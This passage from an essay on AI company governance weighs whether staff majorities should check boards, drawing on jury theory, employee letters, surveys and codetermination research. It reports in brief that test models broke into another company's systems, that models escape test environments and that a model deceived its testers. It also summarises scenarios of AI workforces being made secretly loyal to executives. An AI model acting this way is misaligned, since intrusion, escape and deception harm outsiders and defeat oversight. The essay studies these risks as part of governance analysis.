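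The majority's reliability also depends on who votes. Suppose 100 of the 700 are safety researchers who are right 70% of the time, and the other 600 are guessing. If everyone votes independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time, which is worse than the researchers would do by themselves. If the other 600 are slightly misled and right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about one time in five. A board in that position should poll only the researchers.

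### How far an AI company resembles Condorcet's jury

Staff at these companies are in some ways well placed to judge safety. They use the models every day, many of them understand how training works, and some have seen failures that were never mentioned in board papers. If the question is whether safety tests were rushed, for example, the people who worked there during the testing would plausibly be right well over half the time.

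It is harder to believe that employees form their views independently. People seldom apply to a company whose central project they think is a terrible idea, and those who come to think so later tend to leave. Those who stay read the same internal memos and hear the same leaders explain the strategy. Their shared outlook does harm only if it is wrong, but in that case it will mislead nearly everyone at once, and a count of staff opinion cannot reveal the error.

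Secrecy makes a staff majority weaker evidence about safety. An AI company's safety framework is its published rules on which tests and safeguards a powerful model needs. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who implement such a framework know far more about whether the company is following it than almost anybody else, including senior managers, directors and employees with limited access. An employee on an unrelated team who signs a letter about a dangerous model may know only what the company has told her. Restricting information to a few teams probably leaves most employees relying on the same official summary, though it could in principle make their opinions more independent.

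The workforce has also become less technical. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs grew within a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Epoch AI notes that job openings reflect the people a company hopes to hire rather than those it already employs. Still, people who build or test models make up a shrinking share of the staff who would vote at either company. Salespeople can have good views about safety, but they have no special access to the evidence.

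Open signature lists are also prone to what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People misrepresent what they want because they feel social pressure. In his account, a person weighs the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the likely reaction of others, which depends on how many people have already taken each side. One employee will sign a letter first, another once a hundred colleagues have signed, and a third only when it would look odd not to. So a list can grow from a committed minority to near-unanimity although hardly anybody has changed their mind. By the time nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the 2023 letter, refusing to sign must have been uncomfortable.

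Kuran also observed that people who hide their doubts withhold the facts behind those doubts. This may be the worse effect for a board concerned with safety, because the board can discount a few hundred reluctant signatures but can't take account of a warning that an engineer kept to herself.

Letting people sign anonymously helps with the first effect. When staff of the main AI companies published a statement about the pace of development in July 2026, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Engadget reported that about half the signers withheld their names on an earlier letter, in which Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse certain military uses of AI. Kuran would predict this difference, because the July signers mostly agreed with their chief executives, while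 the earlier signers were pressing theirs to take a stand. The letters also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even when signatures are anonymous, opponents can record their disagreement only in a ballot. A ballot does not bring out details, but private interviews may. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior managers, but warn that some employees will censor themselves even with outside reviewers.

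### Shares and amoral drift

Money can give thousands of people the same bias, even if they never speak to each other. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described a similar effect among shareholders, and coined the term "amoral drift" for the way companies shed their social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a bidder offers a good price for a company because it plans to raise profits by polluting more. A shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that her few shares will not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and sells. If enough shareholders reason like this, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee such a bid start polluting first to keep their jobs, and some pollute even without that threat because they believe the law requires them to maximise returns.

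Hart and Zingales suggested several defences: commitments in the charter, shares with unequal votes, and boards like those of charitable foundations. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic built such defences, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why they still created superstakeholders. Young companies have too little cash to match what scarce researchers and suppliers could get elsewhere, so the companies pay them partly in shares.

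The argument depends on the claim that owning shares makes employees more willing to take risks. Staff on a plain salary usually prefer a stable company, because they may lose their jobs if a gamble fails, while the owners get most of the gains if it succeeds. Shares give employees part of those gains. In most industries the fear of layoffs would still restrain them, but a good AI developer can find another job in weeks. The gains can also be very large. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between one employee share sale in 2023 and the next in early 2024. According to the chapter, while Altman was out of his job, outside investors were withdrawing from employee share sales and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero.

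A hypothetical example shows how far an employee's interests can diverge from the public's. A company worth $80 billion considers delaying a release for three months of extra tests. The delay would lower the company's value by 1%, or $800 million, but would also cut by one percentage point the chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, shared equally among 340 million Americans. On average the delay avoids $10 billion of damage, over twelve times its cost, so it is worthwhile for the country. An employee with $2 million in shares, however, would lose $20,000 from the delay, while her share of the damage avoided would be about $29.

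The calculation changes if the accident could kill her. Suppose she would pay $20,000 to lower her own chance of dying by 0.2 percentage points. Then any delay that reduces everyone's risk by more than that is worth it to her for selfish reasons alone. This is one reason to expect staff who fear human extinction to behave differently from staff who worry about fraud or cyberattacks. But a wholly selfish employee would still vote against a delay that reduced everyone's risk by 0.1 percentage points, even though it would save eight million lives on average in a world of eight billion people.

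Hardly anyone is that selfish, and an employee who cared even slightly about eight million strangers would accept the delay. Both sums therefore measure the temptation and don't predict how employees would vote. Money probably has a subtler effect, making employees slower to believe bad test results and quicker to call the testers overcautious. A small effect of that kind across a whole workforce could lower the accuracy of Condorcet's jurors from 55% to 45%.

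The timing of share sales matters as well as the amount of money at stake. In November 2023 many employees' wealth depended on one tender offer that was due within weeks. OpenAI later moved towards more frequent share sales, partly to satisfy current and former employees, and somebody who has already sold most of her shares has less to lose from a delay. Regular tender offers may therefore make employees somewhat more willing to accept delays for safety, although a rising share price makes their remaining shares more valuable.

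If the argument is even partly right, a board should give more weight to a majority that asks for caution than to an equally large one that asks for speed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that directors initially think a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If staff would sign a letter demanding release 95% of the time when the model is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous, that letter should make the directors about 54% confident that it is safe. If the same staff would sign a letter demanding a halt 30% of the time when the model is dangerous and 3% of the time when it is safe, that letter should make the directors about 91% confident that it is dangerous. This illustrates an old rule of thumb about witnesses, that people are most believable when they speak against their own interests. The rule doesn't always apply here, because some staff gain from caution, including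 safety teams that want more time and money.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes tying employees' pay to safety. A company could promise staff shares after three years, with more if it meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. The chapter raises two difficulties. First, whoever measures safety would control everyone's pay, so it suggests using an outside body similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Second, some dangers may take decades to appear, far longer than any employee would wait for shares. A third difficulty seems at least as serious, which is that staff who lose money when an accident is recorded have a reason not to report it.

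The chapter also discusses paying staff in cash, which the company would raise by selling special bonds. Some would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals, and others would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. Paying staff in cash would remove the conflict more cleanly, but according to the chapter, the company probably could not find enough buyers for the bonds, given the cost of training AI models.

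### What Pacing the Frontier shows about staff

More than a thousand employees of AI companies have publicly supported work that could slow their companies down, although a simple reading of this theory implies that employees with valuable shares should oppose anything that might do so. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems, they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

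The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. The list had 1,134 signers on the first day, when akrolsmir's copy showed 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August it had 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

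The statement is evidence against the crudest version of the superstakeholder argument, in which employees' shares decide their opinions. Many signers presumably own a great deal of stock, yet they signed a document that could one day cost them money. Some went further in their comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

But the signers gave up very little at the time by agreeing to the statement. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they did not call for anybody to slow down yet. If governments ever use the tools, they will presumably slow all the leading companies together, so no signer's employer would fall behind its rivals. The signers wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They also asked nothing of any board, so no director had to delay a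 model, publish a test result or give up revenue. The superstakeholder argument is about an employee whose own company proposes to accept a burden that its competitors will not, and the statement did not address that case. One signer, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, did say he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

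OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees at either company could therefore please management by signing. That doesn't make the signers insincere, but their signatures are much weaker evidence of conviction than signatures on a riskier letter would have been. Their opinions were also less independent, because they had all just read about the same alarming incident and could see the same famous names at the top of the list.

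The signers were also far from a majority. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. By his count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. That is about 350 of OpenAI's more than 10,000 employees, whereas nearly the whole company had signed the 2023 letter. The difference is a poor measure of how much employees care about Altman's job compared with losing control of AI, because the number of signatures depends heavily on circumstances. In 2023, employees' work and savings were at stake that week, and colleagues were chasing every signature. Mowshowitz adds that the organisers of the newer letter seemed to have concentrated on senior people, and that many more than 4% of the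 best-known researchers signed.

Some of the statement's critics thought it was too weak. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares considered the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but complained that it played down the danger. He thought the phrase "emerging risks" would make ordinary readers think of models that sometimes escape their test environments, while signers could take it to mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defends it because vaguer wording let more people sign. That was probably good politics, but the vaguer the text, the less a board can learn from the signatures about what its employees believe.

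Other critics objected that an international slowdown would invite tyranny, or that the signers were protecting their employers' profits. Axios reported a more practical worry among companies and policymakers, that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. The signers had anticipated this by asking for an international effort, though they did not explain how to get one.

### Staff and the public

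Even a majority that met all of Condorcet's conditions could settle only a question of fact. The people who would bear the danger should have a say in how much is acceptable, and most of them do not work for AI companies. Staff opinion differs a good deal from theirs, so it is not a substitute.

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 1,334 of its employees and 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers expected the same for their own jobs. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, according to a summary on the forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에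 대한 차이 연구* (2026). In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers infer that staff and public differ because of their experience with the technology rather than their views of how the economy works.

That is a reasonable inference, and it suggests that staff know something worth hearing. In the same survey, 59% of Anthropic's staff said AI cut the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But hiring could produce the same gap, because people who expect AI to transform the world are the most likely to apply to Anthropic. The 91% figure would be the same whether a thousand people reached their view separately or the company recruited them for holding it. Events by 2030 will show who was right about discoveries. Even if the staff are right about everything in the published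 findings, that would not prove they are good judges of danger, because those findings concern abilities and economic effects.

Surveys about worry also show a wide gap. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described several large surveys of American adults and AI experts. The experts were very optimistic, a "night and day" difference from the public, which was increasingly apprehensive, partly because people feared that nobody can really control AI. The July signers had a similar fear, so on control they may have been closer to the public than to most experts.

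Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. More than 70% wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI, which appears to align them with the staff who signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. But respondents most wanted action on privacy, child safety and companies' liability for harm. The petition covered automated research and none of these three concerns, so it would have been a poor guide for a board to what the public wants.

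## The case for a board that answers to its workforce

Voters do not lose the right to choose a government when they turn out to be poor judges of economics. In the same way, employees might deserve power over an AI company's board even if a majority of them is an unreliable guide to safety. People who think so usually rely on some mix of four claims:

- People who have to obey a company are entitled to a say in how it is run.
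- Staff notice dangers before directors do.
- A board that chooses its own members needs a check, and only the staff have both the knowledge and the bargaining power to provide one.
- A board whose staff have left cannot carry out any mission.

All four arguments are plausible, but each might justify only something weaker than letting staff overrule a safety decision.

### The parallel between a company and a state

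The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic argument that employees have a moral right to govern their company. *Robert Dahl and the Right to Workplace Democracy* (Mayer, 2001) reconstructs it. The argument starts from the principle that people with equally good claims to something that can be divided equally, as votes can, should get equal shares. Suppose an association makes decisions that bind its members, every member's good counts equally, and the members are about equally qualified to judge what it should decide. Then no member has a better claim to power than another, so each has a right to one vote. Dahl took it for granted that the residents of a country meet these conditions, and he argued that the employees of a company meet them too.

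Dahl's *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987) describes companies in which everyone who worked there would have exactly one vote. In larger companies, the staff would elect a board that could appoint and remove the top executives. His main example was the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, which their workers own collectively.

Dahl argued that a company's decisions bind its workers even though it cannot imprison them, because losing one's livelihood is a severe enough penalty to make obedience less than voluntary. He also anticipated the objection that workers are not qualified to run a company. He answered that they have good reason to care about its long-term health, since changing jobs is harder than selling shares and workers therefore usually lose more than investors when a company declines. Neither argument fits AI researchers very well, because they can change jobs easily and so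 have less to fear from dismissal and less reason to worry about the company's long-term health.

In *Firms, States, and Democracy*, González-Ricoy (2014) uses the parallel between firms and states to answer the objection that workers lack expertise. Few citizens could run a finance ministry, but nobody proposes taking away their votes for that reason.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls a workplace a private government when managers can give orders and punish disobedience while treating their decisions as none of the employees' business. This fairly describes the legal position of most American employees. But Anderson is mainly worried about ordinary workers, and she makes an exception for the few who can dictate the terms of their own contracts, as many AI researchers can.

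The usual objection to the parallel between companies and states is that employees can leave. Mayer accepts Dahl's principle of equal shares but thinks it gives employees no right to vote in their company, because they chose to submit to their employer's authority, while most people never chose their country. He thinks the case for workplace democracy depends on its consequences, and that voters may require it by law if they expect it to do good. The political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras examined this objection and five others and found none convincing.

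In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy (2021) argues in more detail that being free to quit does not make a boss's unaccountable power acceptable. An employee who quits leaves the boss in charge of everyone else. Similarly, a dictator who opens the borders is still a dictator, and people who could easily move to the next town still want their own town's government to answer to them. González-Ricoy concedes that engineers with scarce skills can restrain their bosses by threatening to leave, but some citizens can do the same to a state. The actor Gérard Depardieu quickly obtained Russian citizenship in 2013, and other French citizens still needed checks on their government.

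The Depardieu example works because few French citizens could leave as easily as he could, whereas many of an AI company's technical staff could easily leave their jobs. The example of the town is better because it holds even if every resident could move tomorrow. It suggests that AI staff have some claim to a say, though a weaker one than workers who are stuck in their jobs. González-Ricoy says that easy exit may weaken the objection to unchecked authority, and he defends only a requirement that other considerations could in principle outweigh.

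A harder problem is that most of the people most exposed to the risks of AI do not work for the company. A company exercises authority over its staff when it tells them what to build and what they may say in public. A decision to release a model is mostly not an order to staff, and it affects millions of outsiders who never agreed to it and cannot resign. A country's diplomats and soldiers take its orders every day, but they get no extra votes on foreign policy. They do have a special claim to a say in what they are personally ordered to do, and so does an engineer whose employer tells her to adapt a model for a weapon. The parallel between companies and states therefore supports giving staff a say over their own work much more clearly than a say over how much danger the company may impose on strangers.

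Dahl's partial answer was to compare a self-governing company to a local government, which is democratic only within limits set by a wider democracy. If the law strictly controlled dangerous models, a staff-elected board could do only limited harm to outsiders. Where the law is weak, outsiders have to rely on the board, which has no particular reason to put them first if staff elect it.

### What staff know

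Directors work part-time and hear mostly what executives choose to tell them. According to Toner, OpenAI's old board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Most of the board's evidence against Altman came from two of his senior colleagues. Dahl saw this as a general weakness of companies run from the top. He wrote that authoritarian leadership "stifles criticism" and "cuts itself off from intelligence", and gave the American car industry as an example.

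Still, what staff know is a reason for them to inform the board, and showing that they should also command it takes a further argument. A witness in court may know far more about the case than any juror but doesn't vote on the verdict.

One argument for a staff vote is that directors will ignore warnings unless they face consequences for it. There is some truth in this, but a vote would be an odd remedy. If five people on a testing team have seen a model deceive its testers, a company-wide vote leaves the decision to thousands of colleagues who have not. It would be better to let those five reach the directors without going through the chief executive, and to require the directors to reply in writing. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to suppress it, and staff elsewhere may have the same worry about their own chief executive. The reply matters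 too, because employees who never learn what became of their last warning will probably not bother with the next one.

### A check on boards that choose themselves

Nobody could vote out the directors who dismissed Altman, and attorneys general and courts seldom step in. Staff are closer to the board than either, and they can impose significant consequences on it.

People have defended the outcome at OpenAI on several grounds. Most signatories of the letter objected to how the board had acted, while Sutskever wanted to save the company. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave a more mixed defence in a letter to his readers that week, *What's Next for OpenAI* (2023). He wrote that in most companies it would be "a sign of awful governance" if a dismissed chief executive rallied employees against the board and got his job back. But he was glad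 OpenAI's employees had helped reverse the decision, because the board had nearly destroyed so much value "for no apparent reason". He added that "employees have power" and should use their voice wherever they work.

Ng's position is coherent, but it is a judgement about one case and depends on the board having had no good reason for its decision. He was writing before the public knew about the 52-page memo or had heard any testimony. He might well have reached the same view after reading the memo, given how little the directors had checked. But his reasoning doesn't provide a general rule for when staff should reverse a board. "When the board is wrong" can't serve as that rule, because the staff and the board disagree about whether the board is wrong.

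A check is useful if it is more likely to stop a board that is wrong than one that is right. The staff's threat to leave in 2023 was just as likely to stop a board that was right. It worked because the company could not survive without them and Microsoft had promised them all jobs. It would have worked just as well if every line of Sutskever's memo had been accurate, since hardly any of the signatories had read it. Courts and auditors also make mistakes, but unlike the staff, they have to look at the evidence before they decide.

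Isabelle Ferreras has proposed a more orderly check. Penguin Random House's *Worker representation is the first step toward democratizing the economy* describes her plan, in which every large company would have a chamber of workers' representatives with as much power as the board that represents the owners. If an AI company required both such a chamber and its mission guardians to approve a release, staff could block a release but not force one through. This is attractive because staff are more believable when they ask for caution than when they ask for speed.

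But the same rule would apply to every other decision. If both chambers had to agree to dismiss a chief executive, OpenAI's staff would presumably have kept Altman in his job without anyone threatening to resign, and the directors could not have removed a leader they did not trust. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* also warns of gridlock between the chambers, but suggests that a company may resolve it more easily if it serves everyone it affects rather than shareholders alone. In an AI company that might help with disputes over money, but two chambers that both want to protect the public can still disagree about whether a model is safe.

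### When the staff walk out

OpenAI's directors came close to losing nearly all of the company's staff. Any board should therefore find out how staff will react to a decision, explain the decision to them, and sometimes accept a worse option that the company can survive.

This is good advice, but it does not give staff a right to anything. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money and computing power to carry out its mission, and few people conclude that its board ought to answer to Microsoft. The same reasoning would apply to any supplier that can shut the company down, whatever that supplier wants. A board may have to give in to such pressure, as OpenAI's did, but that does not give the people applying it any authority over the decision.

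Another argument for the staff's power to walk out is that it restrains leaders who need their cooperation, because some staff will refuse to help with something terrible. On this view, the power is worth protecting even though staff sometimes misuse it, because losing it would be worse.

### How long the leverage will last

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this idea to AI. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society. Advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person, leaving nobody to refuse orders. The report is mainly about seizing control of whole countries, and it assumes AI much more capable than what existed when it came out in April 2025. But it predicts that the process would begin inside AI companies.

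Many researchers at AI companies now need access to the most powerful models to do their work. Once AI can do the research, executives could replace them and direct a huge automated workforce themselves. In one of the report's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions, but management argues successfully that this would harm productivity. The system replaces the engineers, including those who objected, and carries out unethical orders as long as they are legal.

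AI already writes most of the code at some of these companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google, AI writes 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and engineers review the results, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

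These shares make the companies look less dependent on their engineers than they are. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which examined an earlier claim of this kind, points out that AI lets people produce a lot of code of very little value, which raises AI's share of the total without adding much to output. The Decoder reported that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In an Anthropic poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

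A survey by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, produced a lower estimate. Its respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate how much AI helps them.

Research is harder to automate than coding, though AI has made progress there too. By Anthropic's own count, Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished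 models), and OpenAI says humans are still central to the work (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

The staff's bargaining power depends on whether AI multiplies their work or replaces it. Suppose AI makes each of 700 employees four times as productive. If half of them leave, the company still loses half its output, and rivals whose staff have the same tools soon overtake it. Employees who threaten to leave therefore have about as much leverage as they had in 2023. They lose that leverage when AI can continue a project without them. Even on the generous assumption that all the work Claude leads could continue with nobody there, Anthropic would keep only about a quarter of its research after a complete walkout. No board would risk that, but if the figure were 80%, a board might be willing to let the staff leave.

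Employees probably won't all lose their leverage at the same time. Those whose work AI takes over first will lose it first, and a few dozen senior researchers may keep theirs for years longer. A chief executive would then need to win over those few dozen researchers instead of 700 employees, and they may be the easiest to persuade because they are likely to hold the most valuable shares.

It is not obvious who would benefit from replacing employees with AI systems. In 2023, the need for human cooperation restrained the OpenAI directors who were trying to remove Altman, rather than Altman himself. If the company's workforce had been AI systems that obeyed whichever chief executive the board appointed, the directors could have dismissed him and kept the company running. A board whose role is to protect the company's mission might therefore welcome automation.

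Forethought gives reasons to doubt that boards would be the ones to gain. Executives control the systems day to day, and they could demand unmonitored access to the strongest models on the grounds that it makes them more productive. A chief executive could also order an automated workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. The directors would be unlikely to find out, because employees like Murati and Sutskever, who told the 2023 board what they knew, would no longer be there. This seems the more serious danger, because the power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use to a board if nobody can tell it when dismissal is warranted.

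Employees who want a lasting say have a reason to bargain for written rights soon. A threat to resign works only while the company needs the employees who make it. A right in the company's charter would remain after the company stopped needing them, unless someone amended the charter.

### What staff can reasonably ask for

These objections show that a board should not have a duty to obey the staff. The main ones are that most of the people in danger are outsiders and that a walkout works equally well for good and bad causes. Staff should still have some weaker rights. They should be able to take evidence of danger straight to the directors, without the chief executive's permission or knowledge. The directors should hear from the people who know most about a model before deciding whether to release it, then give the staff their reasons in writing.

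Some of these rights would have made a difference in November 2023. A staff hearing on whether to dismiss Altman would almost certainly have alerted him, so a duty to hear staff needs an exception for decisions that depend on secrecy. A duty to give reasons within a few days could apply even to those decisions. The directors would have had to work out in advance what they could say and whether Murati would stand by it, and staff would have had an actual accusation to judge.

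The case for giving staff a minority of the board's seats is more finely balanced. If employees had elected a seventh director to OpenAI's board of six, the four who voted to remove Altman would still have been a majority. The extra director could have warned them that employees would care strongly about the removal, which Sutskever did not foresee, but could also have told Altman about the plan. Seats would become harder to justify if automation reduced the workforce to a few dozen wealthy researchers, since their representative would speak for very few people. The right to bring evidence to the board would then matter more, because so few people would be able to see what the company was doing.

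With these measures, the directors would hear staff's warning before approving a launch, and an attorney general or a court could later read their written reasons for going ahead. Staff still could not stop a launch that the directors were determined to approve.

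## Employee-elected directors, works councils and unions

German stock corporations have two boards. An executive board runs the company, and a supervisory board, on which no executive may sit, appoints the executives, monitors them and can dismiss them. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) explains that employees elect a third of the supervisory board in firms with 500 to 2,000 staff and half of it in larger ones.

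Employees hold half the seats on the supervisory board, but shareholders can eventually win any vote if they stay united. If the board cannot elect a chair by a two-thirds majority, the shareholders' side chooses one alone. The board votes again after a tie, and if the second vote is also tied, the chair casts an extra vote. On large boards, however, the law slows the dismissal of an executive. The first vote needs a two-thirds majority, and if it fails, a small committee drawn from both sides has a month to find a compromise before a simple majority can decide. OpenAI's directors, who acted secretly in 2023, would have strongly disliked this rule, but under it they would have learned a month earlier how staff were likely to react.

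Works councils operate below board level. Staff in any German workplace with at least five employees may elect one, and about 40% of German workers have one. A council shares decisions with the employer on working hours, leave schedules, the monitoring of staff and dismissal procedures. Many of these decisions require the council's agreement, and an arbitration panel settles the dispute if the two sides fail to agree. The council has no such right over what the company sells, so in a German AI company it could not delay the release of a dangerous model, though it could delay the introduction of software that tracks what engineers do on their computers.

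Britain requires much less of companies. Its Corporate Governance Code suggests three ways for a listed company's board to hear from staff: a director appointed from the workforce, a formal advisory panel, or an existing outside director designated to listen to employees. Companies have favoured the designated director, and only a handful have put an employee on the board. That is not surprising, since employees can neither choose nor remove the designated director, so the arrangement changes nobody's power. Even a director appointed from the workforce need not be elected by employees. The Code does not cover Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, because its parent Alphabet lists its shares in the United States.

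### What economists have measured

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted in 1979 that workers with power on boards would turn the company's assets into pay and perks until investors stopped supplying capital. For a long time nobody could test this well, because German law assigns employee seats by company size, and big companies differ from small ones in many other ways.

A 1994 change in German law made a better test possible. It abolished the one-third rule for stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but only for those incorporated after 10 August that year. Older ones had to keep their employee directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020; journal version 2021) used social security records to compare firms founded shortly before and shortly after the cutoff. As a check, it made the same comparison among limited liability companies,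 which the reform did not affect. A pay difference between older and younger firms that appeared in both types of company could not be attributed to employee directors.

Employee directors had no detectable effect on wages, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a rise of more than about 4%. By comparison, American unions typically raise wages by 10 to 20%. Employee directors also did not change pay inequality within firms or labour's share of revenue. The results for investment contradicted Jensen and Meckling's prediction, though it is less clear by how much. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020) reported that firms with employee directors had 40 to 50% more long-term capital. In their 2026 overview, Jäger and Schoefer say only that capital intensity was, if anything, slightly higher. The more cautious finding seems safer to rely on, and it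 is enough to refute the claim that a few employee directors deter investment.

Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid reached a more negative result in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004). They found that among large listed German companies, those where employees held half the supervisory board seats traded at a 31% discount to those where employees held a third. Shareholders in the companies with evenly split boards also took on more debt and tied the supervisory board's pay more closely to performance, presumably to align it with their own interests. This comparison is less reliable than the 1994 one because companies with evenly split boards are mostly larger, and statistical adjustments cannot fully correct for this. The two findings are still compatible, since giving employees a third of the seats at a small company may not harm investors even if giving them half the seats at a very large one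 costs investors a good deal.

How much the discount matters depends on the board's purpose. A director whose job is to protect the company's mission can accept a lower share price more easily than an ordinary director. But a company that needs billions of dollars for computing power would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, which would give investors more of the influence its founders were trying to limit.

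Finland introduced a weaker system in 1991. Staff in firms with at least 150 employees could demand representation on the board or on an advisory council, mainly so that workers and managers would talk to each other. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms just above that size with smaller ones, before and after the change. Labour productivity rose in the firms the law covered. Those firms also laid off fewer people in the recession of the early 1990s, and their wages rose slightly, if at all.

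The share of employees who quit the Finnish firms did not change, although Hirschman's theory suggests that people who gain a voice should be less inclined to leave. This is discouraging for any AI company that hopes to calm a restless workforce by giving it representation. The Finnish firms were not losing star researchers to rivals, and the effect might be larger where people leave over matters of principle, but there is no evidence of that yet.

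In a review of the research, *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2021), Jäger, Shakked Noy and Schoefer also studied the economy-wide effects of ten major reforms across 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019. They compared each reforming country with a blend of similar countries that had not reformed. They found no significant effect on wage growth, labour's share of income, productivity growth or economic growth, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. They argued that codetermination does little because employee directors can nearly always be outvoted, many European workplaces already consult staff informally, and strong unions and labour laws may already deal with the problems that board seats would address.

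The last two reasons suggest that the results may not apply to California, where both conditions are weaker. A more recent study of large French companies that had to add employee directors in 2015 eases this concern somewhat. It found similarly small effects, even though unions and managers get on much worse in France than in Germany.

This research measures wages, jobs, investment, productivity and share prices, but not harm to people outside the company, which an AI company's board is supposed to prevent. Researchers could in principle use the 1994 reform to study such harm, by comparing pollution or product recalls at companies on either side of the cutoff. For now there are only anecdotes. In the most famous one, employees held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The employee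 directors may well have known nothing about it, and the shareholders' directors did no better. But some engineers knew, and having employee directors did not bring that information to the board.

### Hansmann's objection

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, gave a different reason for keeping employees out of control in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Shareholders mostly want a higher return, so they can settle a disagreement by asking which choice makes more money. Employees have no such shared test because their interests differ. Older staff care about pensions, younger staff care about promotion, and people in a department that may close want it kept open. If they govern the firm, they spend time bargaining and forming factions, and a majority can enrich itself at the others' expense. Hansmann pointed out that employees tend to own and run firms successfully where they do similar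 work on similar terms, as partners in a law firm do.

OpenAI in 2023 might have passed his test, since nearly all its employees signed the same letter. Workforces at the leading companies look less uniform now. A researcher with millions of dollars in shares, a salesperson who joined last month and a member of the safety team would each see a delayed release differently. One elected director would have to represent all three, and would probably side with whichever group had the most votes.

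The German evidence does not refute Hansmann. Codetermination does little harm to firms there partly because shareholders can break any deadlock, so the studies are weak evidence of what would happen if employees held a majority. Hansmann also assumes that the alternative to employee control is a group of owners with one simple aim. An AI company with mission guardians has already given up that single aim. Its directors have to weigh safety against progress and cannot use a share price to settle the question, so they could split into factions even if employees elected none of them.

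### The union drive at Google DeepMind

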